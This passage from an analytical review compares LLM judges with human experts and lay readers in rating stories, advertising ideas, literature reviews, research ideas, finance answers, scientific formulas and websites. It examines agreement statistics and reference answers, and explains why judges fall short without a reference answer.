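Ismayilzada and colleagues used a regression to find which story features predicted each group's ratings. Using more different words predicted higher ratings from non-experts (a standardised coefficient of 0.37) and judges (0.42), but barely predicted the experts' ratings (0.03). Stories that were unlike the others written from the same three words got higher ratings from experts (0.56) but lower ratings from non-experts (−0.32) and judges (−0.58).

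The experts had an advantage on that last feature because each of them read all 431 stories and could notice how much the AI stories repeated themselves. The phrase "in the heart of the", for example, appeared 33 times in the AI stories. A non-expert rated about 14 stories on average, and the LLM judges apparently scored each story separately. Some of the difference may come from how much each group had read, since a story is less charming to someone who has already read many like it. Showing the LLM judges a batch of stories at once would test this.

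Another weakness is that the "experts" were two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience. They could tell human stories from AI ones 94% of the time, compared with 81% for non-experts and 71% for LLM judges. Any dislike of AI writing on principle could therefore have affected their scores even though the labels were hidden.

A newer study, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), found a much smaller difference among human readers. It compared 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other recent models. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers outside universities, rated the stories on 11 qualities. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each quality in a separate prompt. The table gives average scores out of five for seven of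 the qualities.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
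| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI stories. It favoured them by much more than people did on novelty, authenticity and fluency. But people also gave AI stories higher average scores on 10 of the 11 qualities, though only the differences for elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant. On overall creativity, the judge favoured AI stories by 0.10 points and people by 0.11. Only the judge's preference was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied.

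That lack of variation is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the judge. The judge gave all 100 AI stories the maximum score on six qualities, including creativity and originality, so a developer couldn't use these scores to choose between GPT-5.2's stories and Mistral's, let alone to train a model to write better ones. We would also expect such uniform scores if judges have trouble telling AI stories apart.

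On the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, Kendall's tau between its scores and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Elaboration had the highest tau of the 11 qualities. It is probably the easiest to judge, since it depends on how much detail a story contains.

These correlations would be low even for an excellent judge. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and readers differ a lot. Suppose two readers' ratings of the same story have a correlation of 0.2. A judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all readers would then have a correlation of only:

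√(2.2 × 0.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 0.2)) = √(0.44 / 1.24) ≈ 0.60

with the average of 2.2 ratings. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.4. Against that ceiling, 0.31 for elaboration looks respectable and 0.23 for creativity looks mediocre, while 0.01 for surprise is still a failure. The 0.2 is only an assumption, so the ceiling could be higher or lower.

Translation could also have hidden stylistic differences between the human and AI stories. Readers could choose between English and Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating a human plot in an AI's prose.

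The result also comes from a single judge, released in 2024 and much weaker than the models whose stories it scored. Tutone and colleagues chose it because it is open and reproducible, and acknowledge that other judges may differ.

### Advertising ideas

The largest group of professionals judged very short texts. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people working in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare pairs of ideas that 16 language models wrote for 100 brands. The ideas were "insights" of under ten words, campaign ideas of under 50 words, and "wild ideas" meant to provoke discussion. The professionals cast 11,012 votes, and three LLM judges compared the same pairs in both orders, using three prompts.

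Bhat and colleagues at the company Springboards.ai compared the judges' rankings of the 16 models with the professionals' rankings. The 27 rank correlations (Spearman's rho) range from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 are at or below 0.35. The next table averages them over the three prompts.

| Kind of idea | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild ideas | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Campaign ideas | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
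| Insights | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The judges came closest to the professionals on the wild ideas, which sound like the most subjective of the three. They did worst on insights, where a professional decides whether a single sentence says something true and unexpected about customers. Judges may lack the experience to do this, but a text of under ten words also gives any grader little to assess.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that LLM judges shouldn't select or rank models for this work. The correlations are too low to justify trusting a judge, but they make the judges look more wrong than they were, because the professionals hardly distinguished between the models. Their favourite would beat their least favourite only 61% of the time. Each model appeared in about 460 comparisons for each kind of idea, which gives its rating a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between the first and last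 models in the overall ranking was only 0.45, so much of the order in the middle is luck. Comparing the rankings from two random halves of the professionals' votes would give a human baseline for the correlations.

Professionals also differ in taste, as Hopkins and colleagues found with adverts and web pages. This may be another reason no model stood out.

### Which readers do judges resemble?

Whether a judge resembles expert or ordinary readers matters more if the two groups like different writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) measured this difference in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had three AI models and writers from leading MFA programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other readers with college degrees compared human and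 AI passages without knowing which was which.

The study tested two kinds of AI passage. For the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The percentages below, calculated from the study's odds ratios, show how often each group preferred the AI passage for its writing quality.

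| Readers | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI | Kappa, instructions only | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| College-educated | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With ordinary AI writing, the MFA-trained readers preferred the human passage nearly three times out of four, while the other readers leaned towards the AI. When the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing. So the experts seem to have disliked something in the way chatbots usually write, which fine-tuning largely removed.

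The MFA-trained readers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have favoured a style that their programmes teach. They still preferred the passages from fine-tuned models, which suggests that any such bias didn't determine their choices.

The college-educated readers barely agreed with one another, so resembling them means little more than matching their average preference. That average is well established because there were so many readers, but it is a poor guide to what any one reader will like. Even a judge that matched it perfectly would often disagree with an individual reader.

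No LLM judge took part in that experiment. The most direct evidence on whether LLM judges resemble experts or non-experts comes from Ismayilzada and colleagues, who had all three groups rate the same stories. The judges' ratings were closer to the non-experts'. LLM judges also match Reddit votes better than they match the choices of trained annotators or professional writers, which suggests the same pattern, though these results come from different texts and models.

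LLM judges seem to resemble non-expert readers only when choosing between human and AI writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't predict which of two AI stories crowdworkers would prefer, and Llama's scores for surprise were unrelated to those of a largely non-expert group. Nor does the resemblance hold for LLM judges in general, since the judge that Narayanan tested on news summaries agreed much more closely with experts than with crowdworkers.

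The 240 pairs of passages from the MFA experiment could settle the matter, because experts and ordinary readers have already compared them. A judge that agrees with ordinary readers should prefer the AI passage whether the AI was fine-tuned or only given instructions, while one that agrees with the experts should prefer the AI passage after fine-tuning and the human passage otherwise. If a judge favours typical chatbot prose, its preference for the AI passages should be weaker after fine-tuning, whereas both groups of readers liked them more.

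## How far do judges differ from researchers on scientific writing and research ideas?

Any careful reader can check whether a paper cited in a literature review supports the sentence that cites it, but only someone who knows the field can assess choices such as how the review groups earlier work. In the two largest tests, on answers to research questions and on literature reviews, LLM judges agreed with researchers much less than researchers agreed with each other. On research ideas and plans, LLM judges have often done about as well as another expert, but experts tend to disagree a lot about those.

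### Answers to research questions

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. The site finds relevant passages, two language models use them to write answers, and the researcher votes for the better one. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site also collects votes from the wider research community.

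The researchers tested LLM judges on 500 votes from each of four areas: natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. They left out ties, so random guessing would match 50% of the votes. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching 65.1% of the 2,000 votes. GPT-5 matched 63.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 57.5%.

For the human baseline, a second expert with a similar background voted on another sample of 400 comparisons. The two experts agreed on 82% of them, about 17 points more than o3's score. Their agreement was highest in healthcare (87%) and lowest in the humanities and social sciences (78%). The judges' scores pool all four areas, so they don't show whether the judges' agreement with experts varies in the same way.

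The 17-point gap is approximate because the two samples differ. The experts' sample seems to include ties, since 82% agreement on a choice between two options would give a kappa of about 0.64, and the reported (weighted) kappa is 0.76. Without ties, the experts would probably have agreed more often, making the gap wider.

On the other hand, some votes from the wider community are poor, which would limit any judge's score. When three of the researchers reviewed 133 of these votes, they found 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. A judge that agreed with every reasonable vote, disagreed with every wrong one and guessed on the debatable ones would match about 82% of such votes, which is still 17 points above o3.

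*SciArena* also tested whether experts' votes were consistent over time, which few of these studies do. Experts who voted again on the same answers at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Some may have remembered their first vote. But if memory doesn't explain the result, experts disagree with each other more than with their own earlier votes, so part of their disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion rather than random error.

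### Literature reviews

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, ran a similar test on whole literature reviews, using topics from well-cited surveys of AI research. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare pairs of drafts on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written them. Each pair contained a draft from one of nine AI systems and a draft from either another system or a human expert. For each of five qualities, the participant chose one draft, a tie or "both bad".

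The judge was Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It compared 500 of the pairs, once each, with a minimal prompt.

| Quality | Judge agrees with expert | Two experts agree | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 24.7 |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 0.2 |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | −6.4 |
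| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 25.5 |

The judge's agreement is nearly the same across the five qualities, while the experts' varies widely. The experts' figures are also much less certain, since all five match whole numbers out of 36 and so probably come from only 36 pairs of votes. With a sample that small, the true gaps on claim support, structure and suggestions could be moderate in either direction. The gaps on coverage and overall usefulness are too large to be explained by chance.

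The scoring method pulls the judge's figures towards 50%, because the judge got half credit whenever the expert chose a tie or "both bad". That can't easily explain the two large gaps, since about 70% of the experts' votes would have to be ties or "both bad" for the judge to match the experts' 86% on the rest.

A more likely reason for the gap on coverage is that the experts could follow citations and search for missing papers, while the judge's prompt contained only the topic and the two drafts. It is hard to notice that a review omits an important paper without already knowing that the paper exists.

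### Human drafts and AI drafts

*LitReview Arena* also compares how the judge and the experts rank the ten competitors, and here the pattern seems to be reversed. The rank correlation is highest on coverage, at 0.55, followed by 0.47 on structure, 0.44 on claim support and 0.43 on suggestions. The study concludes that judges handle coverage moderately well and become unreliable when the task requires synthesis.

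However, most of the mismatch comes from one competitor, the human drafts. On all five qualities, the experts ranked them first and the judge ranked them eighth out of ten. The next table compares the reported correlations with ones calculated from the published ratings without the human drafts.

| Quality | Reported rho, all ten | Rho for the nine AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 0.55 | 0.78 |
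| Support for claims | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Among AI systems, the judge's rankings on structure and suggestions matched the experts' almost exactly, and they matched least on coverage. The columns aren't perfectly comparable. With the human drafts included, the published ratings give a correlation of 0.50 on coverage, slightly below the reported figure, and 0.56 to 0.65 on the other four qualities, well above the reported figures. The study may have ranked the systems on the 500 sampled pairs alone. The nine systems also differed widely in quality, which made them easy to rank. Even so, the judge failed at comparing human reviews with AI ones, and these results don't support the idea that it failed at assessing synthesis in general.

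That failure probably lowered its agreement on single pairs too. In matches between a human draft and an AI draft, experts preferred the human draft in 77% of those with a clear winner. Based on its ratings, the judge would choose the human draft in only about 18% of these matches, if all nine systems met the human drafts equally often. At that rate, it could have agreed with the experts on at most 41% of them, which is worse than guessing. If about 30% of the 500 pairs included a human draft, the judge must have agreed with experts on roughly 70% of the others.

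The study suggests that the judge scores model-like fluency as quality, much as judges have favoured AI-written stories over human-written ones. The drafts may also have differed in length and layout. Rewriting the human drafts in an AI system's style, without changing their content, would help separate these explanations.

Stronger judges given the same kind of prompt did better on overall usefulness, with rank correlations of 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.47 for Qwen. A judge that ranks the top competitor eighth can't score above 0.66, so both stronger judges must have placed the human drafts higher than eighth. On claim support, though, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, lower than Qwen.

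Examples of expert verdicts also helped. For each comparison, a system called LitJudge gives the model up to three earlier cases with a similar structure, three on similar topics, and three research gaps taken from human drafts. This raised Qwen's correlation on overall usefulness from 0.47 to 0.79 and Claude's from 0.81 to 0.98. Random examples alone raised Qwen's to 0.63, about half the improvement. Human drafts win most of their matches, so a judge could gain a lot from the examples just by learning to favour human writing. Results for the AI systems alone would show whether it learned anything else.

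### Research reports and the choice of expert

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined how the choice of experts and questions affects measured agreement. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored long reports that six AI systems had written in answer to computer science questions. It gave each report four scores, and their average was the overall score:

- answer recall, the share of necessary points that the report covers
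- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

Five experts, four of them with PhDs, ranked the reports by overall preference, with two experts ranking each set. On 600 pairs of reports, the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% and the experts agreed with each other on 55.0%, a gap of 3.4 points. Ties counted as a third verdict, so random guessing would score well below 50%.

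The experts contradicted each other less often than their 55% agreement rate suggests. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% when pairs that only one expert called a tie get half credit. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, even if every remaining pair qualified, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite reports on 17% of pairs.

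The gap stayed small in a rerun with other models as judges. Overall agreement ranged from 51.5% for GPT-5 to 57.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is slightly above the experts' own figure.

Two smaller experiments varied the experts' knowledge and the question they answered. In the first, four "near-experts" judged reports on 20 existing questions in or close to their own fields. In the second, five "deep experts" wrote 25 questions on topics they knew very well and judged the resulting reports. Both groups gave an overall preference and rated the qualities that the judge scores. The table shows how often each of the judge's scores favoured the same report as the experts did.

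| Judge's score | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

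Agreement between the judge and the experts depended heavily on what the experts were asked. The judge's answer-recall score had only 25% agreement with experts' overall preferences, but agreement more than doubled when the experts rated answer recall itself. For citations, agreement rose further when the judge and experts checked the same claims, to 75% for precision and 69% for recall. The experts had previously picked their own claims to check, so some of the apparent disagreement was about different sentences.

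The effect of expertise is less certain. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles near-experts more than deep experts, because it agreed with 65% of near-experts' judgments overall and 57% of deep experts'. But with only 60 pairs in one group and 75 in the other, that difference could easily be due to chance. On answer relevance, the judge agreed more with the deep experts. The two groups also judged different questions, and one of the six AI systems differed between them. No second expert judged the same reports, so deep experts might agree with each other no more often than the judge agrees with them.

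In a follow-up, deep experts and near-experts looked again at paragraphs where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, this time with the judge's reasons. Both groups insisted on their own answer in only 15–17% of cases. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Some near-experts may have been correcting mistakes, and others may have accepted a confident explanation because they knew less.

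Agreement also depends on which systems are compared, as it did on MT-Bench. It rose for both experts and judges when Hwang and colleagues limited the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality. The gaps between judges and humans that they collect from other benchmarks of research reports vary widely. Judges were 18 percentage points behind the human baseline on OpenScholar (50% against 68%), nine behind on ResearchQA (75% against 84%), and three ahead on DeepResearch Bench (71% against 68%).

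### Research ideas

Nobody knows how good a research idea is until someone does the research, and often not even then. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), AI agents developed research ideas, ran small experiments and wrote up the results. A GPT-5.5 judge then compared the reports. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people compared each of the ten pairs.

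The judge agreed with a single expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These rates are comparable because both measure agreement with one expert. In the simple model used earlier, experts who agree 58% of the time are each right 70% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with each expert on only 70% of comparisons.

The result is still weak evidence that the judge is better than an expert. With ten pairs, the judge's 95% confidence interval is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The experts may also have agreed so little because some read long technical reports quickly. Asking each person to judge several pairs, including one with an obvious flaw, would help reveal careless reading.

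*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used scores instead of pairwise comparisons. Three experts scored 72 AI research ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra, one of the judges, had also generated all the ideas, working with six ideation systems. Averaged over the six qualities, its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43.

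Whether Astra falls short of the experts depends on how its 0.59 correlation with their scores was calculated. If 0.59 is an average of its correlations with individual experts, Astra did as well as they did. If it is a correlation with the mean of all three experts' scores, a judge as good as the experts should reach about 0.67, and Astra is 0.08 behind. With 72 ideas, neither difference is clearly more than chance.

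Astra was judging ideas generated by its own model, but scoring them all too high by the same amount would not change the correlation. The check doesn't cover the study's other main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which scores differently. For one set of ideas, Astra's importance scores averaged 4.18 out of 5 and Opus's averaged 3.26.

Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, and it was also the one on which the experts agreed least. To examine what the judges' soundness scores measure, Liu and colleagues expanded short ideas into detailed plans without changing the central idea. For the better of their two systems, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while the score for importance fell slightly.

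They conclude that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is. A more charitable reading is that the longer versions state assumptions the short ones left out, which gives a careful reader more reason to think the argument holds. Experts didn't score the longer versions, so it isn't clear whether they would have raised their scores too.

### Research plans and proposals

Three LLM judges disagreed sharply with each other when they compared research plans for Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The researchers had trained a model to write better research plans, and the judges compared its plans with those of the original model. 25 machine learning experts compared the same plans, with three experts judging each of 100 pairs and 45 minutes allotted to each judgement. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of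 the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |

The top two percentages look better than they are, because always choosing the trained model's plan would have matched the majority about as often. GPT-5 and Gemini differ more clearly in kappa, though each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2.

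Claude's result is no better than chance, possibly because it gave more weight to simplicity than the experts did. The experts found the trained model's plans less feasible and slightly less clear to carry out, but preferred them overall because they were more thorough. A judge that gave feasibility more weight would often choose the other plan, even if it assessed both correctly. A developer who used only Claude to compare the plans would have missed an improvement that experts saw.

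The experts didn't agree much either. All three preferred the same plan in only 33 of the 100 pairs. If the rest were all two-to-one splits, two experts agreed about 55% of the time. Three people who each chose the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, whatever the plans contained, would be unanimous on about 37 pairs. The experts' choices must have depended on what the plans contained, because otherwise GPT-5 could hardly have reached a kappa of 0.44 with the majority. Tied scores probably reduced the number of unanimous pairs.

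Goel and colleagues say that agreement is generally higher on objective criteria than on subjective ones. For GPT-5, agreement was 84% on whether a plan met the stated requirements and 66% on whether it was clear to execute. Kappa was 0.33 for both, so the difference in percentages comes from different levels of chance agreement.

In rubric grading, the judges agreed with experts at least 89% of the time when experts marked an item as not met, but only 22–49% of the time when experts marked it as met. Experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, while the judges had to fail it if that part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines. Because they applied different standards, the disagreement isn't good evidence of who applied either standard better.

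Human agreement on this kind of work can be fairly high. In Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, two annotators compared AI-written research proposals with reference proposals, which GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from records of funded projects. The annotators agreed on which proposal was more original in 86.7% of cases, while GPT-5.1 agreed with humans in 72.4%. On likely impact, the annotators agreed in 80.0% of cases, and a model trained to predict citations agreed with them in 76.7%.

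These percentages are consistent with a sample of about 30 comparisons, so even the 14-point gap on originality could be chance. Some of the pairs may also have been easy to judge. The weaker models in the study beat the reference proposals less than 5% of the time, and people agree more often when one proposal is plainly worse. Another problem is that GPT-5.1 judged proposals against references it had written.

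### Is scientific writing one category?

Five of these results measure how often two graders prefer the same piece of work, so they can be compared, although the studies treated ties differently.

| Work | Judge | Judge's agreement | Human baseline | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews, overall usefulness | Qwen3-235B | 61% | 86% | 25 |
| Answers to research questions | o3 | 65% | 82% | 17 |
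| Research proposals, originality | GPT-5.1 | 72% | 87% | 14 |
| Research proposals, impact | Citation model | 77% | 80% | 3 |
| AI research reports | GPT-5.5 | 68% | 58% | −10 |

The gap between judges and experts varies by 35 points across the five rows, too much for a single "scientific writing" figure to be useful. The human baseline varies by 29 points and the judges' agreement with experts by only 16, so the gap looks small for AI research reports mainly because the experts agreed so little with each other. GPT-5.5 matched experts on those reports only slightly more often than o3 did on answers to research questions, where o3 was far behind the human baseline.

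Dividing the work into reviews, answers and ideas doesn't explain the pattern well either. The gap between judges and researchers differs for originality and impact on the same proposals, and on long research reports it can be 18 points or none, depending on the benchmark. In literature reviews, the gap depended more on whether a human wrote one of the drafts and whether the judge needed to know about papers that neither draft mentioned. None of these experiments had a judge review a submitted paper alongside human referees, so they provide little evidence about AI peer review.

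Developers can most safely use these judges to rank AI systems that differ clearly in quality. Qwen did this almost as well as experts on literature reviews, despite its minimal prompt. But a developer relying on Qwen would also have concluded that AI systems already write better reviews than human experts, although experts preferred the human draft about three times out of four.

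## Do judges keep pace with experts when the work can be checked?

One explanation for the results so far is that an LLM judge does well when it has the right answer or can work it out, and badly when it has to recognise quality without one. This would account for the 93% agreement on final answers in data analysis, where the judge had a reference answer, and the much lower agreement on stories and literature reviews. A direct test on finance, maths and reasoning questions supports this. But judges have also fallen far behind people on websites and customer-service tasks, even though a person or a program can test whether that work succeeded. A judge's performance seems to depend less on whether the work can be checked than on whether the judge itself has the evidence, tools and knowledge to check it.

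### Judges that already have the answer

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues had 54 models and three annotators score 1,994 answers to questions about technical documents, company records and other texts. A full answer scored 1, a partial one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The models had a reference answer for each question. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.80.

Han and colleagues class 27 of the models as performing at human level, although most of these scored slightly below the annotators' average and only five matched or beat it. The lowest kappa among the 27 was 0.75. GPT-4.1 almost matched the annotators, with 0.79.

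A judge with a reference answer doesn't seem to need much general ability, since comparing an answer with a correct one takes much less knowledge than producing the correct one. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa (0.81). Mistral NeMo, which has only 12 billion parameters, reached 0.77, higher than both GPT-4o (0.73) and the chat version of GPT-5 (0.72). But a Llama model with one billion parameters scored close to zero, so there is a lower limit.

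A detailed rubric can supply part of the answer too. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 law and finance questions from 182 professionals, who also wrote 10 to 30 grading criteria for each. Every criterion had to be objective and contain all the information a grader would need. For example, a response might lose points for discussing a particular section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. A grader can apply that criterion without knowing any tax law, by checking whether the response discusses the section.

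Two experts and three LLM judges then applied the criteria to responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks.

| Grader | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro-F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The comparison is fair because it scores both LLM judges and experts against one expert at a time. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so there is no clear gap.

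Still, 0.59 is modest agreement between experts on criteria that are meant to be objective. Two graders who agree on what a legal argument should contain can disagree on whether a response contains it. This result also doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 could recognise good legal advice without the professionals' criteria.

### Judges of scientific formulas

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, had AI agents look for formulas that explain scientific data. They used LLM judges for three decisions that are hard to automate, and gave each judge something to check against:

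- **Validity:** GPT-5.4-mini decided whether a formula met the scientific requirements in a rubric, and could run code to test it. One formula in nuclear physics, for instance, fitted the data well but included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.
- **Structure:** GPT-5.4-mini compared a formula with the hidden one that had generated the data.
- **Memory:** GPT-4.1 decided whether a formula that a model had written without seeing any data matched the published one.

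Five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 submissions for each decision without seeing the judge's labels. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the judge and the researchers' combined verdict, usually the majority. For structure, which has five levels, kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily.

| Decision | Judge with the experts' combined verdict | Two experts, average | Two experts, range |
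|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Memory | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.88 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This flatters the judges, because a majority of five is easier to match than a single expert. Suppose each expert is right with probability p, their errors are independent, and the two labels are equally common. The kappa between two experts is then (2p − 1)². The majority of five is almost always right, so a sixth expert's kappa with it is about 2p − 1, the square root of that figure:

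- Validity: √0.87 ≈ 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the judge
- Memory: √0.76 ≈ 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the judge

By this estimate, the judges are about 0.1 behind an expert on both decisions. The real gaps are probably smaller, because experts tend to disagree about the same difficult items, which makes the majority less reliable than the calculation assumes. The judges are close to expert level but probably still slightly below it.

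### A direct test of the explanation

In all of these studies, the judge had a reference answer, a rubric or a correct formula. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that help matters by giving the same judges the same work with and without it. It also recorded whether each judge could answer the questions itself.

Nine financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions, such as how a telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts, with a full answer to each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. The analysts marked the finance responses, and a mix of analysts and researchers marked the rest. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict.

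Five of the six models then acted as judges. The next table gives their kappas with the human verdicts when they had to pick the one correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Solved the question, no reference | Failed the question, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Failed, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
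| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. A correct reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had answered wrongly from 0.30 to 0.83, so most of the difficulty came from not having the answer rather than from the questions being harder for anyone to grade. With references, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did as well as GPT-4o without them on questions each had answered correctly, and much better on those each had answered wrongly.

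Asking a judge to write its own reference answer first is a poor substitute for giving it a correct one. With this method, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. A judge that writes a wrong answer tends to approve responses that make the same mistake.

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference. These results cover only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and the judges marked one response at a time.

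| Reference given to the judges | Kappa with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, after people had confirmed it was correct | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A correct reference answer from a model was nearly as useful as one from an expert. A plausible wrong answer did far more harm than an irrelevant one. Wrong references are a practical problem because developers often use model-written ones without checking them. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

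The study doesn't report a kappa between the human graders, but we can estimate one. All three graders gave the same verdict on 54% of responses, and only two of the three agreed on about 32%. On the responses that Krumdick and colleagues kept, two graders therefore agreed about 75% of the time, even though they could see the correct answer. If the two verdicts were about equally common, the kappa between two graders was roughly 0.5, and another expert would have a kappa of about 0.6 with the consensus. On single responses, GPT-4o with a reference had a kappa of 0.59 on questions it had solved and 0.81 on those it hadn't. So a judge with a reference may already do as well as a human expert.

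All the judges date from 2024, and current models can answer many more questions of this kind. If the explanation is right, current models should also be better at judging correctness, as newer models were when Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench. But developers learn most from questions that their best models often get wrong, and a judge from the same generation is likely to get many of those wrong too.

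### Websites

LLM judges fell behind people at comparing websites, even though anyone can test whether a website works by clicking on it. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of web pages and apps, with each pair built by AI models from the same request, such as "build a book review page". Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds used rubrics to pick the better one or call a tie. People matched these verdicts on 84.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1, the best LLM judge, matched them on 70.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did almost as well.

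The 14-point gap is hard to attribute to a weak model, since GPT-4.1 was level with experts on the criteria in *PRBench* and almost level with annotators in *Judge's Verdict*. One obvious difference is that it couldn't use the websites and had only their code and a screenshot of each opening page. It relied almost entirely on the code. Removing the code lowered its agreement by nearly ten points, while removing the screenshots lowered it by less than one.

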